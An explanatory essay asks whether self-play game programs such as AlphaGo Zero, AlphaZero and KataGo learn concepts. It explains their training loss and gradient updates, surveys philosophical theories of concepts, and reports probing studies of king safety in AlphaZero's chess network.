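# Can an AI trained only to win learn concepts? Self-play, narrow objectives and how far they carry over

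## What is the claim, and how does a system trained by self-play learn?

In June 2018 *The Atlantic* published *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay on artificial intelligence by Henry Kissinger, national-security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. Kissinger argued that people lack the philosophy they need for machines that learn on their own. He began thinking about the subject after a conference talk about a computer program that played Go, an East Asian board game. The program learned by self-play, meaning that it played against copies of itself and used the results to improve. Kissinger based much of his argument about AI in general on his understanding of what such programs do. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, a philosophical reply, Hui (2019) read the essay as an announcement that machines are overtaking the human reason on which the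 Enlightenment built.

Kissinger discusses Go under his second worry, that AI may reach the goals people set for it and change how people think along the way. He writes that Go used to have "varied, layered purposes". People played to win, but also to learn strategies they could use elsewhere in life. AI, by contrast, "knows only one purpose: to win". He puts "learns" in quotation marks and says AI does this "not conceptually but mathematically, by marginal adjustments to its algorithms". He then asks, "Does this single-minded insistence on prevailing characterize all AI?"

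That is three claims in a few lines. Game-playing AI learns by mathematics and without concepts. It has a single purpose, winning. And perhaps, since Kissinger only asks, all AI is like this. The claims stand or fall separately. A chess professional may care about nothing except winning and still think in concepts such as a weak king or a bad bishop, so a single purpose does not rule concepts out. Nor would a finding about Go programs carry over by itself to a system that someone trained on another task with another measure of success. (The claim about purpose also sits oddly with an earlier line in the essay, where AI "establishes its own objectives".)

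The rules of Go are simple. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A connected group of stones is removed when the opponent fills every empty point directly next to it. The player whose stones occupy and surround more points in total wins. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt a Go program from scratch, told Dwarkesh in *Eric Jang* that a player may give up some stones to capture more elsewhere. In chess, the pieces start on the board, each kind moves in its own way, and the aim is to trap the enemy king. Many games end in a draw. Both games require players to weigh a gain now against a gain much later, without being able to calculate everything in between.

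Neither chess nor Go has hidden information or dice, so in principle a computer could find the best move by following every line of play to its end. In practice, there are far too many lines to search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates their number as b to the power d, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of a game. For chess, b is about 35 and d about 80, which gives roughly 10^123 lines. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, which gives roughly 10^360.

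So a program has to cut the search down. It can stop early and estimate who is winning, and it can look only at moves that seem promising. In the programs Kissinger had in mind, neural networks do both jobs. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns one list of numbers, here a description of the board, into another. Training changes adjustable numbers in these operations, called parameters. A policy network outputs a probability for each possible move, and a value network outputs a single number that predicts the result of the game.

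### From AlphaGo to KataGo

Kissinger says that AlphaGo was given the basic rules of Go, played innumerable games against itself and went on to beat the best players in the world. This describes AlphaGo poorly, though it is a fair account of a later program, AlphaZero.

AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind presented in 2016, first learned from human games. Silver and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server and trained a policy network to predict the human's next move. After 340 million training steps, it predicted the move correctly 57% of the time. The network then improved through self-play, playing against earlier versions of itself for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved network beat the version trained only on human games in more than 80% of their games. Finally, a value network learned to predict the winner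 from 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game.

AlphaGo still relied on human play during matches. Its search took candidate moves from the network trained to imitate people, because this worked better than using the stronger self-play network. The team guessed that humans pick a more varied set of promising moves.

Kissinger also describes what these machines do as "unprecedented memorization and computation". The value network in the same work did memorise at first. The team had trained it on complete human games, in which neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share a result, so it could learn the result of each game individually. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions from its training data and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by drawing every position from a separate game, after which the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. A network that predicts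 almost as well on new positions as on familiar ones must be doing more than recalling them, but this alone doesn't show that it has concepts.

Training on human games complicates any test of whether a system can learn concepts only by trying to win, because any human idea in the network may have been copied from those games. The versions of AlphaGo that beat the professionals had all trained on human games. One beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, another beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top players in January 2017.

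Later in 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described a clean case of learning by self-play. AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters and never trained on a human game. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, the team trained an identical network on human moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but it lost to AlphaGo Zero, which had overtaken it in playing strength within a day.

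AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) first described it. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018), reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a reigning computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. When Kissinger names AlphaZero near the end of his essay, he correctly says that it had the rules, no human games and a few hours of training.

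The word "general" in these titles describes the method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero as open source (Zhou and Riis, 2022, *Impartial Games*), so other people rebuilt it. The most important rebuild for Go is KataGo. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it from random play in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, with about a fiftieth of the computation that Facebook had used for its own replication, ELF OpenGo. KataGo's parameters are public, so outsiders can examine it and experiment on it. Its training has continued since the original run, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports more than 15,000 processor-days for the latest networks, compared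 with 513 for that run. The paper describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

### The training loop

AlphaZero's training starts with a network full of random parameters. Given a position s, the network returns a list p, with a probability for each move, and a number v between −1 and 1, the predicted result for the player whose turn it is:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The symbol θ stands for all the parameters. AlphaGo had separate networks for policy and value. Since AlphaGo Zero, one network has produced both outputs, though people still call its two parts the policy network and the value network. At the start of training, both outputs are noise.

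Before each move the program runs a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. In training AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation begins at the current position and walks down through the moves that the search has already explored. At every position on the way it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, and P is the network's probability for it. N(s,a) counts the simulations that have gone through the move, the sum under the root adds up those counts for all moves b in the position, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. A move with a high probability and few visits has a large second term, so the search tries it. Each visit shrinks that term, so after a while the search keeps choosing the move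 only if its average evaluation stays high.

When the walk reaches a position outside the explored tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes that value, v, in the average for each move that led there. If the game has ended, the search uses the exact result given by the rules instead. Early in training, when the network's output is useless, these results are the only reliable values in the tree.

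After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, π. In an invented position with three legal moves, the network might give the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the 800 simulations might visit them 200, 560 and 40 times. Then π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network alone favoured the first move, but the search, which explored what could follow each move, favours the second. The search can be wrong, but Silver and colleagues report that it usually picks much stronger moves than the network alone. They rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

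The program now plays a move, drawing it at random according to π, and does the same for the other side. A little noise in the network's probabilities makes the search occasionally explore unlikely moves. Play continues to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result z as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

The program then stores every position from the game with two labels. One is π, the move probabilities that the search computed there. The other is z, the game's result from the point of view of the player to move. If White wins a game of 80 moves, 40 positions are labelled +1 and 40 are labelled −1, even if White stood badly in some of them before Black blundered. This makes z a crude label, which Wu describes as a single noisy result for an entire game.

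Finally the computer draws a batch of stored positions, measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly to narrow the gap. The next games use the new parameters. Better outputs make for a better search, and a better search makes for better labels. (AlphaGo Zero had an extra check, in which a new network took over the self-play games only if it beat the current one in more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped the check and always plays with the latest parameters.)

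### What comes from outside

DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, an announcement for general readers, describes the system as learning from wins, losses and draws, which is true but leaves out most of the labels. The result gives the network one piece of information per game, while the search gives it a list of move probabilities at every position, and the policy output learns from these lists. Dwarkesh sees this as the method's strength, because with a better move to learn from at every turn, the system doesn't have to work out afterwards which of its moves deserved the credit for a win.

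But the search only combines the network's evaluations with the rules, which determine the position each move leads to and who has won a finished game. The result z also comes from applying the rules to the last position. So the rules of the game are the only outside information, and the system produces everything else by applying them. AlphaZero's chess network trained on 44 million games, whose results would fit into less than nine megabytes as a list of wins, draws and losses.

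Silver and colleagues list a few small additions, none of which is strategic advice. The input has the shape of the board, the number of legal moves in a typical position sets the amount of random noise, and overlong chess and shogi games count as draws. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning.

KataGo differs in that its network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. Wu explains that this helps locate mistakes. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the position was to blame, whereas a label for every point places the error in that corner. These extra labels also follow from the rules, so KataGo still learns without human games, but it has more than a win objective, which is a training signal that records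 only who won. This matters if someone finds something like the idea of territory inside KataGo, because Wu included a target for it in the training.

### The loss

The gap between outputs and labels has an exact definition, the loss. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the same one:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicts 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. Over many games, predicting the average result keeps this term smallest. If positions of a certain kind lead to six wins and four losses in every ten games, the best value for v is 0.2.

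The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search. For each move, it multiplies the search's probability by the logarithm of the network's, then adds these products up and reverses the sign. In the invented position above, where p is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and π is (0.25, 0.70, 0.05), the term is about 1.09. Its minimum would be about 0.75, reached if the network matched the search exactly. The term does not include the game's result. It measures how closely the network imitates its own play after the extra computation of the search.

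The third term adds up the squares of all the parameters and multiplies the sum by a small constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It pulls each parameter slightly towards zero, so parameters stay large only when that helps fit the data. This discourages overfitting, in which a network fits chance details of its training positions and does badly on new ones.

The loss as a whole rewards accurate prediction. The system plays to win because the search favors moves with high predicted results and the programmers scored a win as +1. If they had used −1 for a win and +1 for a loss throughout, the same code would learn to lose.

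### One gradient step

Shrinking the parameters' task to a single number shows what a "marginal adjustment" is. Let the network have one parameter w, and let its prediction be

v = tanh(w)

The function tanh converts any number to one between −1 and 1. AlphaGo Zero's value output ends in the same function, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college. If w is 0.2, v is about 0.197, a prediction that a win is slightly more likely than a loss. If the player then wins, z is 1 and the squared error is about 0.644.

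Which way should w move, and how far? The answer is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Leaving the other two terms of the loss aside, it is

dl/dw = −2(z − v)(1 − v²) = −2 × 0.803 × 0.961 ≈ −1.54

The minus sign means that the loss falls as w rises. A gradient step moves w against the gradient by a small fraction of its size. That fraction is the learning rate, here 0.01:

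w = 0.2 + 0.01 × 1.54 ≈ 0.215

The new prediction is tanh(0.215), about 0.212, and the squared error drops to about 0.621. This single update, after one win, raises the network's rating of this position by 0.015.

A loss would have moved w further in the opposite direction, to about 0.177, because the prediction favoured a win and the error would have been larger. Move probabilities also change in small steps, and in this example the change is even smaller. If we treat the raw score behind each probability in the invented three-move position as a parameter, one step at the same learning rate raises the probability of the move that the search preferred from 0.300 to about 0.3015.

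A real training step adjusts millions of parameters at once, using the gradient averaged over a batch of positions. AlphaZero used batches of 4,096. Silver and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.2 and lowered it in three stages to 0.0002, to make the adjustments smaller as training went on.

Kissinger's phrase is therefore half right. The adjustments are marginal and mathematical, but training adjusts only the network's parameters, not the program's algorithms. The search procedure, the loss and the layout of the network stay as the programmers wrote them.

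### How many steps

The published runs differ in size, though each took a very large number of very small steps.

| Training run | Self-play games | Training steps | Positions per step | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 700,000 | 2,048 | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 3.1 million | 2,048 | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 9 hours |
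| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 account) | 21 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 34 hours |

Wu reports 4.2 million games and 241 million training samples for KataGo's main run. The Go run that Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 took 13 days.

The times in the table are short in large part because of the hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games, producing about 1,400 chess games a second. The network trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, a total of almost 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. Kissinger remarks that AlphaZero took a few hours to reach a level of skill that took humans 1,500 years. That is true of elapsed time, but AlphaZero played tens of millions of games in those hours.

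Explaining one small step does not settle what many of them add up to, and the people who built these systems answered that question differently from Kissinger. Silver and colleagues credit AlphaGo Zero with "a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts", including influence, territory and the life and death of groups. They based this on its games. After three hours of training, the program grabbed stones greedily, as a human beginner does. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. Human beginners learn early about ladders, long chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. These observations describe how the program played, so someone who agrees with Kissinger can accept them all and reply that a purely mathematical process would also produce good moves.

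## What would count as learning a concept?

Silver and colleagues credited AlphaGo Zero with Go concepts because of how it played. Whether good play is enough depends on what having a concept involves, which philosophers have never agreed on. *Concepts*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Margolis and Laurence (2023), begins with the little that most theorists accept, which is that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts and that people use them to categorise, infer, remember, learn and decide.

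One idea from Go can serve as an example for all the theories. A group of stones is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, even by moving first. This is usually because the group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone played into one eye has no empty point next to it, and the rules don't let it stay there while the other eye is open. So the opponent can never fill either. Living groups come in many shapes and sizes, and a beginner who understands eyes can recognise ones that look nothing like the first example. A theory of concepts should explain what that beginner has learned.

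### Sorting, inferring and recombining

Michael Dummett, Anthony Kenny and others hold that a concept is an ability. On this view, as Margolis and Laurence explain, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. If sorting is what matters, a Go player with the concept ALIVE can pick out the living groups on a board. There is good reason to think Go programs can do this, since a program that treated living and dead groups alike would waste moves on both and lose. This reasoning doesn't depend on what is inside the program. Daniel Dennett pointed out that people can sensibly describe a chess computer as thinking it should bring its queen out early, even when they know from its code that nothing in it represents that thought.

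But a thermometer sorts temperatures reliably without having a concept of heat. Robert Brandom uses this comparison to argue that animals have no concepts, because their internal states respond to the environment but play no proper part in inference. On this view, a concept is a role in reasoning. Someone who has the concept BACHELOR can conclude that a bachelor is an unmarried man. A Go player who has the concept ALIVE can conclude that a living group needs no more defence, that its points will count at the end, and that enemy stones trapped against it may be in trouble. A player who labelled every group correctly but drew none of these conclusions would not, on this view, have the concept.

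Margolis and Laurence note that nobody has settled which inferences a thinker needs to make to have a concept, and that many animals do far more than detect things. For example, some birds that hide food fetch the perishable items first. They also move the food later if another bird watched them hide it, but only if they have stolen food themselves.

Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), set a different condition, the generality constraint. Anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". A Go player who can think "the corner group is alive" and "the centre group is cut off" can also think "the corner group is cut off". Suppose a system reacted correctly to living groups in corners and to cut-off groups in the centre, but could not combine these properties and locations in any other way. By this condition, it would lack the concepts of being alive and being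 cut off.

Philosophers disagree about how much generality a thinker needs. *The Generality of Particular Thought* raises objections to two arguments for Evans's strong version of this requirement and defends a weaker one. If a thinker only has to recombine ideas within a reasonable range, a Go program could have concepts even though its whole world consists of points, stones and moves.

The design of a Go network gives it some generality from the start. AlphaGo's networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board. A detector that responds to an eye on the left will also respond to one on the right. This lets the network go from "a is alive" to "b is alive" when the shapes are similar, but it doesn't ensure that the network can combine being alive with being cut off.

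Jerry Fodor explained why human thought is so general by proposing that concepts are symbols in the mind, which combine into thoughts much as words combine into sentences. In his view, the thought that Black's group will outlast White's in a race to capture contains a symbol for each group and one for OUTLASTS. A mind that can build OUTLASTS(Black, White) therefore already has every symbol it needs for OUTLASTS(White, Black).

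In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into an argument against neural networks as theories of the mind. People who understand "John saw Mary" always understand "Mary saw John", a property they called systematicity. They argued that symbols explain this property, whereas a network might represent one sentence without the other. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour, but if every speaker turned out to know all four and never just three, the list wouldn't explain why. For these critics, a theory must not only produce systematic behaviour but also explain why the behaviour could hardly be otherwise.

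Symbols may explain less about systematicity than Fodor thought. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Kenneth Aizawa's objection that a machine can compute over symbols without being systematic, since a programmer could let it form "John loves Mary" but block "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that such systems are possible, but reply that the block takes an extra rule, whereas a network lacks systematicity unless someone builds it in or training happens to produce it.

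Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested a recent attempt to meet the challenge, a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained on many small artificial languages. In these languages, some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The network had to apply a familiar operation to a word it had seen only on its own. In the new tests, it struggled with rules even slightly outside the range of its training and behaved unsystematically on many problems within that range.

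### Does "mathematically" rule out "conceptually"?

The same system may learn both mathematically and conceptually, though Kissinger treats these as alternatives. "Mathematically" describes how the system changes, while "conceptually" can describe what it has as a result. A human Go player also learns through small changes in the synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and nobody concludes from this that the player has no concept of a living group.

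David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave this kind of argument its standard form in *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and what physically carries them out. A cash register adds by following a procedure on digits, which gears or circuits carry out. Describing only the gears does not count against the claim that the machine adds. Similarly, a full record of AlphaZero's training would list every change to its parameters but would not show whether the final parameters represent living groups.

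Paul Churchland went further and described human concepts in the vocabulary of networks. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), he treated each pattern of activity across a set of neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Learning adjusts the connections until this space divides into useful regions, each centred on a typical example, and having a concept consists in having such a region. If Churchland was right, people acquire concepts by the very kind of process that Kissinger contrasts with conceptual learning. (He is an awkward ally for anyone who wants to credit machines with ordinary thoughts, because he also wanted science to abandon the everyday psychology of beliefs and desires.)

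*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) notes that even Fodor and Pylyshyn, who were critics of networks, accepted that a network might implement a mind that works with symbols. Fodor also took concepts to be physical things, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares to words on a page or data packets in a cable. So for Fodor, knowing that a system consists of adjustable connections does not settle whether it has concepts.

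Fodor's view of learning challenges the other half of Kissinger's contrast. He argued that models of concept learning all amount to testing hypotheses. To learn ALIVE this way, a beginner would have to test a guess about which groups are alive, and the correct guess already contains the concept. By 2008 he had concluded that nobody learns any concept, and that people acquire most of them through biological processes with no psychological description. If so, humans don't learn "conceptually" either. Few philosophers agree. Margolis and Laurence object that people get a concept such as PURGATORY from books and sermons, which they can do only by understanding what they read or hear.

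That objection suggests a better reading of Kissinger. Perhaps "learning conceptually" means learning with the help of concepts one already has, through explanations, comparisons and advice. Human beginners learn Go this way, but AlphaZero did not, since nobody explained anything to it. On this reading, Kissinger would be right about how AlphaZero learned, but whether it ended up with concepts would still be an open question.

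### Can the method limit the result?

The best defence of Kissinger is to accept all this about levels but argue that the way a system learns may still limit what it can learn. Training on game results rewards whatever predicts those results. If groups of a certain shape nearly always live, a network can do well by learning that statistical regularity from the games it played, without learning why those groups live.

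Research on human concepts offers a way to tell the two apart. According to prototype theory, people classify things by their similarity to typical examples, which explains why they recognise an apple as a fruit faster than they recognise a plum as one. But if surgeons alter a dog to look exactly like a raccoon, most people, including children, say that it is still a dog. They base their answer on what they think makes something a dog rather than on its appearance. Appearance can also be misleading in Go, where a group of stones may look safe although one of its eyes is false.

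In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) defend the idea that networks can understand, but they also say that a language model learns to distinguish two things only if the distinction improves its predictions. By the same reasoning, if an unusual kind of false eye decided only one training game in a million, it would barely affect the gradient, and the network might never learn to spot it.

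Yet small adjustments can also produce a general rule. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues examined its parameters and found that it now represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. This happened only when training included a penalty on large parameters, like the one in AlphaGo Zero's loss.

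Addition is a favourable case, because one exact rule generates all 12,769 possible sums, and a compact rule needs smaller parameters than a long list. Some parts of Go are similar. Two eyes make a group safe anywhere on the board, so a network could store that principle more compactly than a list of safe positions. Other judgements, such as how much a wall of stones facing the centre is worth, have no exact rule. The experiment shows that gradient steps can take a network beyond memorised cases. Researchers can only find out whether this happened in a particular Go network, and for which ideas, by examining that network.

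### What philosophers have found in such networks

Empiricist philosophers have long held that we form general ideas by abstracting from experience, but they struggled to explain how abstraction works. John Locke's idea of a triangle was supposed to cover every triangle while having no particular angles, and George Berkeley replied that he could form no such idea. Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that deep convolutional networks show how abstraction can work. Through a process he calls transformational abstraction, their layers repeatedly transform images so that pictures of the same kind of thing become more alike despite differences in position, angle or lighting. A network can then treat many different triangles alike without needing a picture of a triangle in general. Buckner thinks these networks process information in a different way from those of the 1980s, and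 don't just have more computing power.

People have long worried that abstraction is circular, because a learner must know which figures to compare before it can extract what triangles have in common. In the image-recognition tasks that made these networks famous, people solve this problem by labelling the pictures. AlphaGo Zero received no labels for living groups. If it came to treat living groups alike, it did so because they had similar effects on the search and the result. That would support Buckner's empiricism more strongly than image recognition does. KataGo would be a weaker case, since its extra labels come close to marking which groups lived.

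Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, judges AlphaGo by the standards psychologists apply to animals. In one experiment, ravens saw food hanging from a perch on a long string. Some reached it on the first trial by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and standing on it. Psychologists who call this insight usually mean that the animal tries out actions mentally before performing them, and that it understands general properties of objects, such as weight or rigidity, that apply far beyond the present task.

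Halina credits AlphaGo with something like the mental trial, because its tree search explores moves without committing to them and can reach moves that its training did not favour. But she finds no general understanding in it. AlphaGo's model of the world covers only the standard game, and she says, following Lake and colleagues, that it cannot successfully play even slight variants. Tibetan Go, for example, gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, and in the Korean variant bangneki, the loser pays a fixed wager for every ten points of the losing margin. Human players can usually adapt to such changes.

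This comparison isn't quite fair because AlphaGo has no input for a rule change such as the new corner bonus. A human player who didn't know about the bonus would miss it too. A fairer test would give the program an input for the new rule, then check whether it still used what it had learned about living groups.

Halina also sees a drawback in how people learn. Players rely on proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", and on josekis, standard sequences that they consider balanced for both sides. AlphaGo often left a joseki unfinished to play elsewhere, and it sometimes crawled repeatedly along the second line to its advantage. Halina suggests that concepts that help people learn can also stop them from considering unusual moves. Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was an achievement of the system itself. Both views leave open whether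 AlphaGo has concepts, since a novel and successful move might come from search alone.

Beckmann and Queloz look inside the network instead. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: having concepts, keeping track of facts, and grasping a principle that connects facts, as in the addition experiment. To count as a concept, an internal state should respond to the many forms in which a thing appears, and more strongly to that thing than to anything else. It must also affect what the system does, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. For this last condition, they draw on Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that training gives internal states a function by selecting them for their effects. If training selected a state in a Go network because it marked living groups, then responding to a dead group would be a mistake.

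Their main example from games is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on records of the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without being shown a board, and its training did not reward winning. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple models that predict a chosen piece of information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input). The probes identified the contents of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

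A sceptic can object that a system may contain information without representing it. Scientists can find jet streams in a climate model's output, but no one thinks the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz have a good answer in the intervention experiments. When researchers changed the activations that stood for a disc, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. Even so, a network can have a representation and use it only some of the time. Nanda and colleagues found signs that this network relied less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were then enough.

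### Five tests

It helps to fix the tests before looking at results from Go and chess networks, because people tend to move the standard once a machine has met it. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, describes an apparent consensus among critical scholars that deep learning is not intelligent at all, and includes AlphaGo among his examples. The accounts above suggest five tests:

1. A researcher can read the concept off the network. This serves the view of concepts as mental representations, including Fodor's, though it doesn't show that the representation works like a word in a sentence. Those who see concepts as abilities don't need it, as Dennett's chess computer illustrates. It is also the easiest test to pass by accident, since a powerful probe may work out the answer for itself.
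2. The network uses the concept. If researchers change the internal state that seems to mean "this group is alive", the program should stop defending the group or start to, and change its prediction of the result accordingly. This serves the view of concepts as roles in inference. The more separate consequences change in the right direction, the better the evidence.
3. The concept holds in rare cases. A network that knows what makes a group alive should recognise an odd living group that never came up in training, and a dead one that looks safe. This serves the ability view and is the most direct check on whether the network has learned only what usually happens.
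4. The system can reuse the concept in a new task. It might have to apply ALIVE under changed rules, or combine it with an idea it has never met it with before. This serves Evans and Fodor, and it is where Halina finds AlphaGo lacking.
5. Someone else can learn the concept from the system. This serves philosophers who tie concepts to a shared language, and it bears on Kissinger's regret for a game from which people took strategies into the rest of life. The evidence has to come from inside the network. People can learn about tides by watching the sea, which has no concepts to teach.

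Failing a test counts against having a concept only under the accounts that use that test. A raven that solves the string problem cannot explain its solution, and a chess professional may be hopeless at Go, but both could still have learned concepts under other accounts.

Some philosophers would not be satisfied by a pass on all five tests. Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be false, and that this understanding comes only from interpreting what others say. On his view, a network that never takes part in conversation has no concepts, however well it plays. Margolis and Laurence reply that this is a very high standard, and that speech doesn't prove what someone is thinking either. Fodor and Pylyshyn would want an explanation of why the network had to be systematic, which no list of successes provides. John Searle held that running a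 program is never enough for understanding. John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith held that a system that doesn't care about the game doesn't understand it.

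## Do concepts form inside a network trained only to win?

The first two tests are whether a researcher can detect a concept in a network and whether the network uses it. AlphaZero's chess network suits both tests because it never trained on human games. Chess also suits them because players have named many concepts, and programmers have written formulas for many of these.

King safety is one of these concepts. It depends largely on whether the king is sheltered behind its own pawns and whether enemy pieces are aimed at it. Stockfish 8, a chess program with a handwritten evaluation, computes a king safety score from the position of the pieces. AlphaZero's training contained no such formula. If its network represents king safety, it learned to do so because this helped it predict moves and results.

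### Reading king safety off the network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021; journal version 2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. The team, which included former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero on chess again for a million steps and saved copies of the network along the way.

To probe for king safety, the researchers first need examples. They take 100,000 positions from human games and let Stockfish's formula give each one a score c, which is White's king safety minus Black's. (The human games serve only for this examination.) They then feed each position to the network and stop after one of its 20 layers. At that point the network has computed 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board. The probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results:

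g = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A computer chooses w and b to bring g as close as possible to Stockfish's score. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to manage with a small share of the activations. Finally, the researchers try the probe on 30,000 positions that played no part in choosing the weights. They measure its success as

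r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average score. Suppose four test positions have king-safety scores of −40, 0, 10 and 30, and the probe predicts −30, 10, 10 and 20. The squared errors add up to 300. Guessing the average, 0, every time would have given 2,600, so r² is 1 − 300/2,600, or about 0.88. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that only ever guesses the average scores 0.

The probe has to be this simple because the board already contains everything Stockfish's formula uses, so a more powerful probe could compute the score itself. If a simple probe can predict the score, the network has probably already done most of the computation. McGrath and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of probe on the raw board. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to make sure the method didn't find "concepts" where there were none.

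They repeated the procedure for every layer, many of the saved networks and a long list of concepts. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish, including material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility, threats and space. The team wrote another 116, including ones for forks, pins and pawn structure.

### What the network learned, and when

Many of the concepts were present in the network. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, which combines all its separate terms, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards after 64,000 training steps. It was very low early in training, started to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. A second training run gave similar results.

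Many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. The network's opening play changed in the same period. When White opens with 1.e4, moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, Black has four standard replies. The untrained network gave these four moves 20% of the probability because it treated all 20 legal moves alike. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, their share rose to 80%.

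Probe accuracy also varied with depth in the network. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move became more accurate all the way through the network. Each of AlphaZero's layers combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to follow a bishop across the board. For Stockfish's general measure of threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses such information as an intermediate result and then discards it or stores it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

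Probes did badly on some concepts, including the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop and several other ideas about pawns. This may be a limitation of the method, since there are many pawns on the board and the probe may use only a few activations.

The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the concept scores. Material started to matter at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. When they used only the number of pieces of each type, the weight for each type settled near the value beginners learn from books. Kramnik, who had not yet seen these results, looked at games between saved versions of the program and came to much the same view. He thought the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step one because it valued material properly, and the 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step one mainly because it understood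 king safety better.

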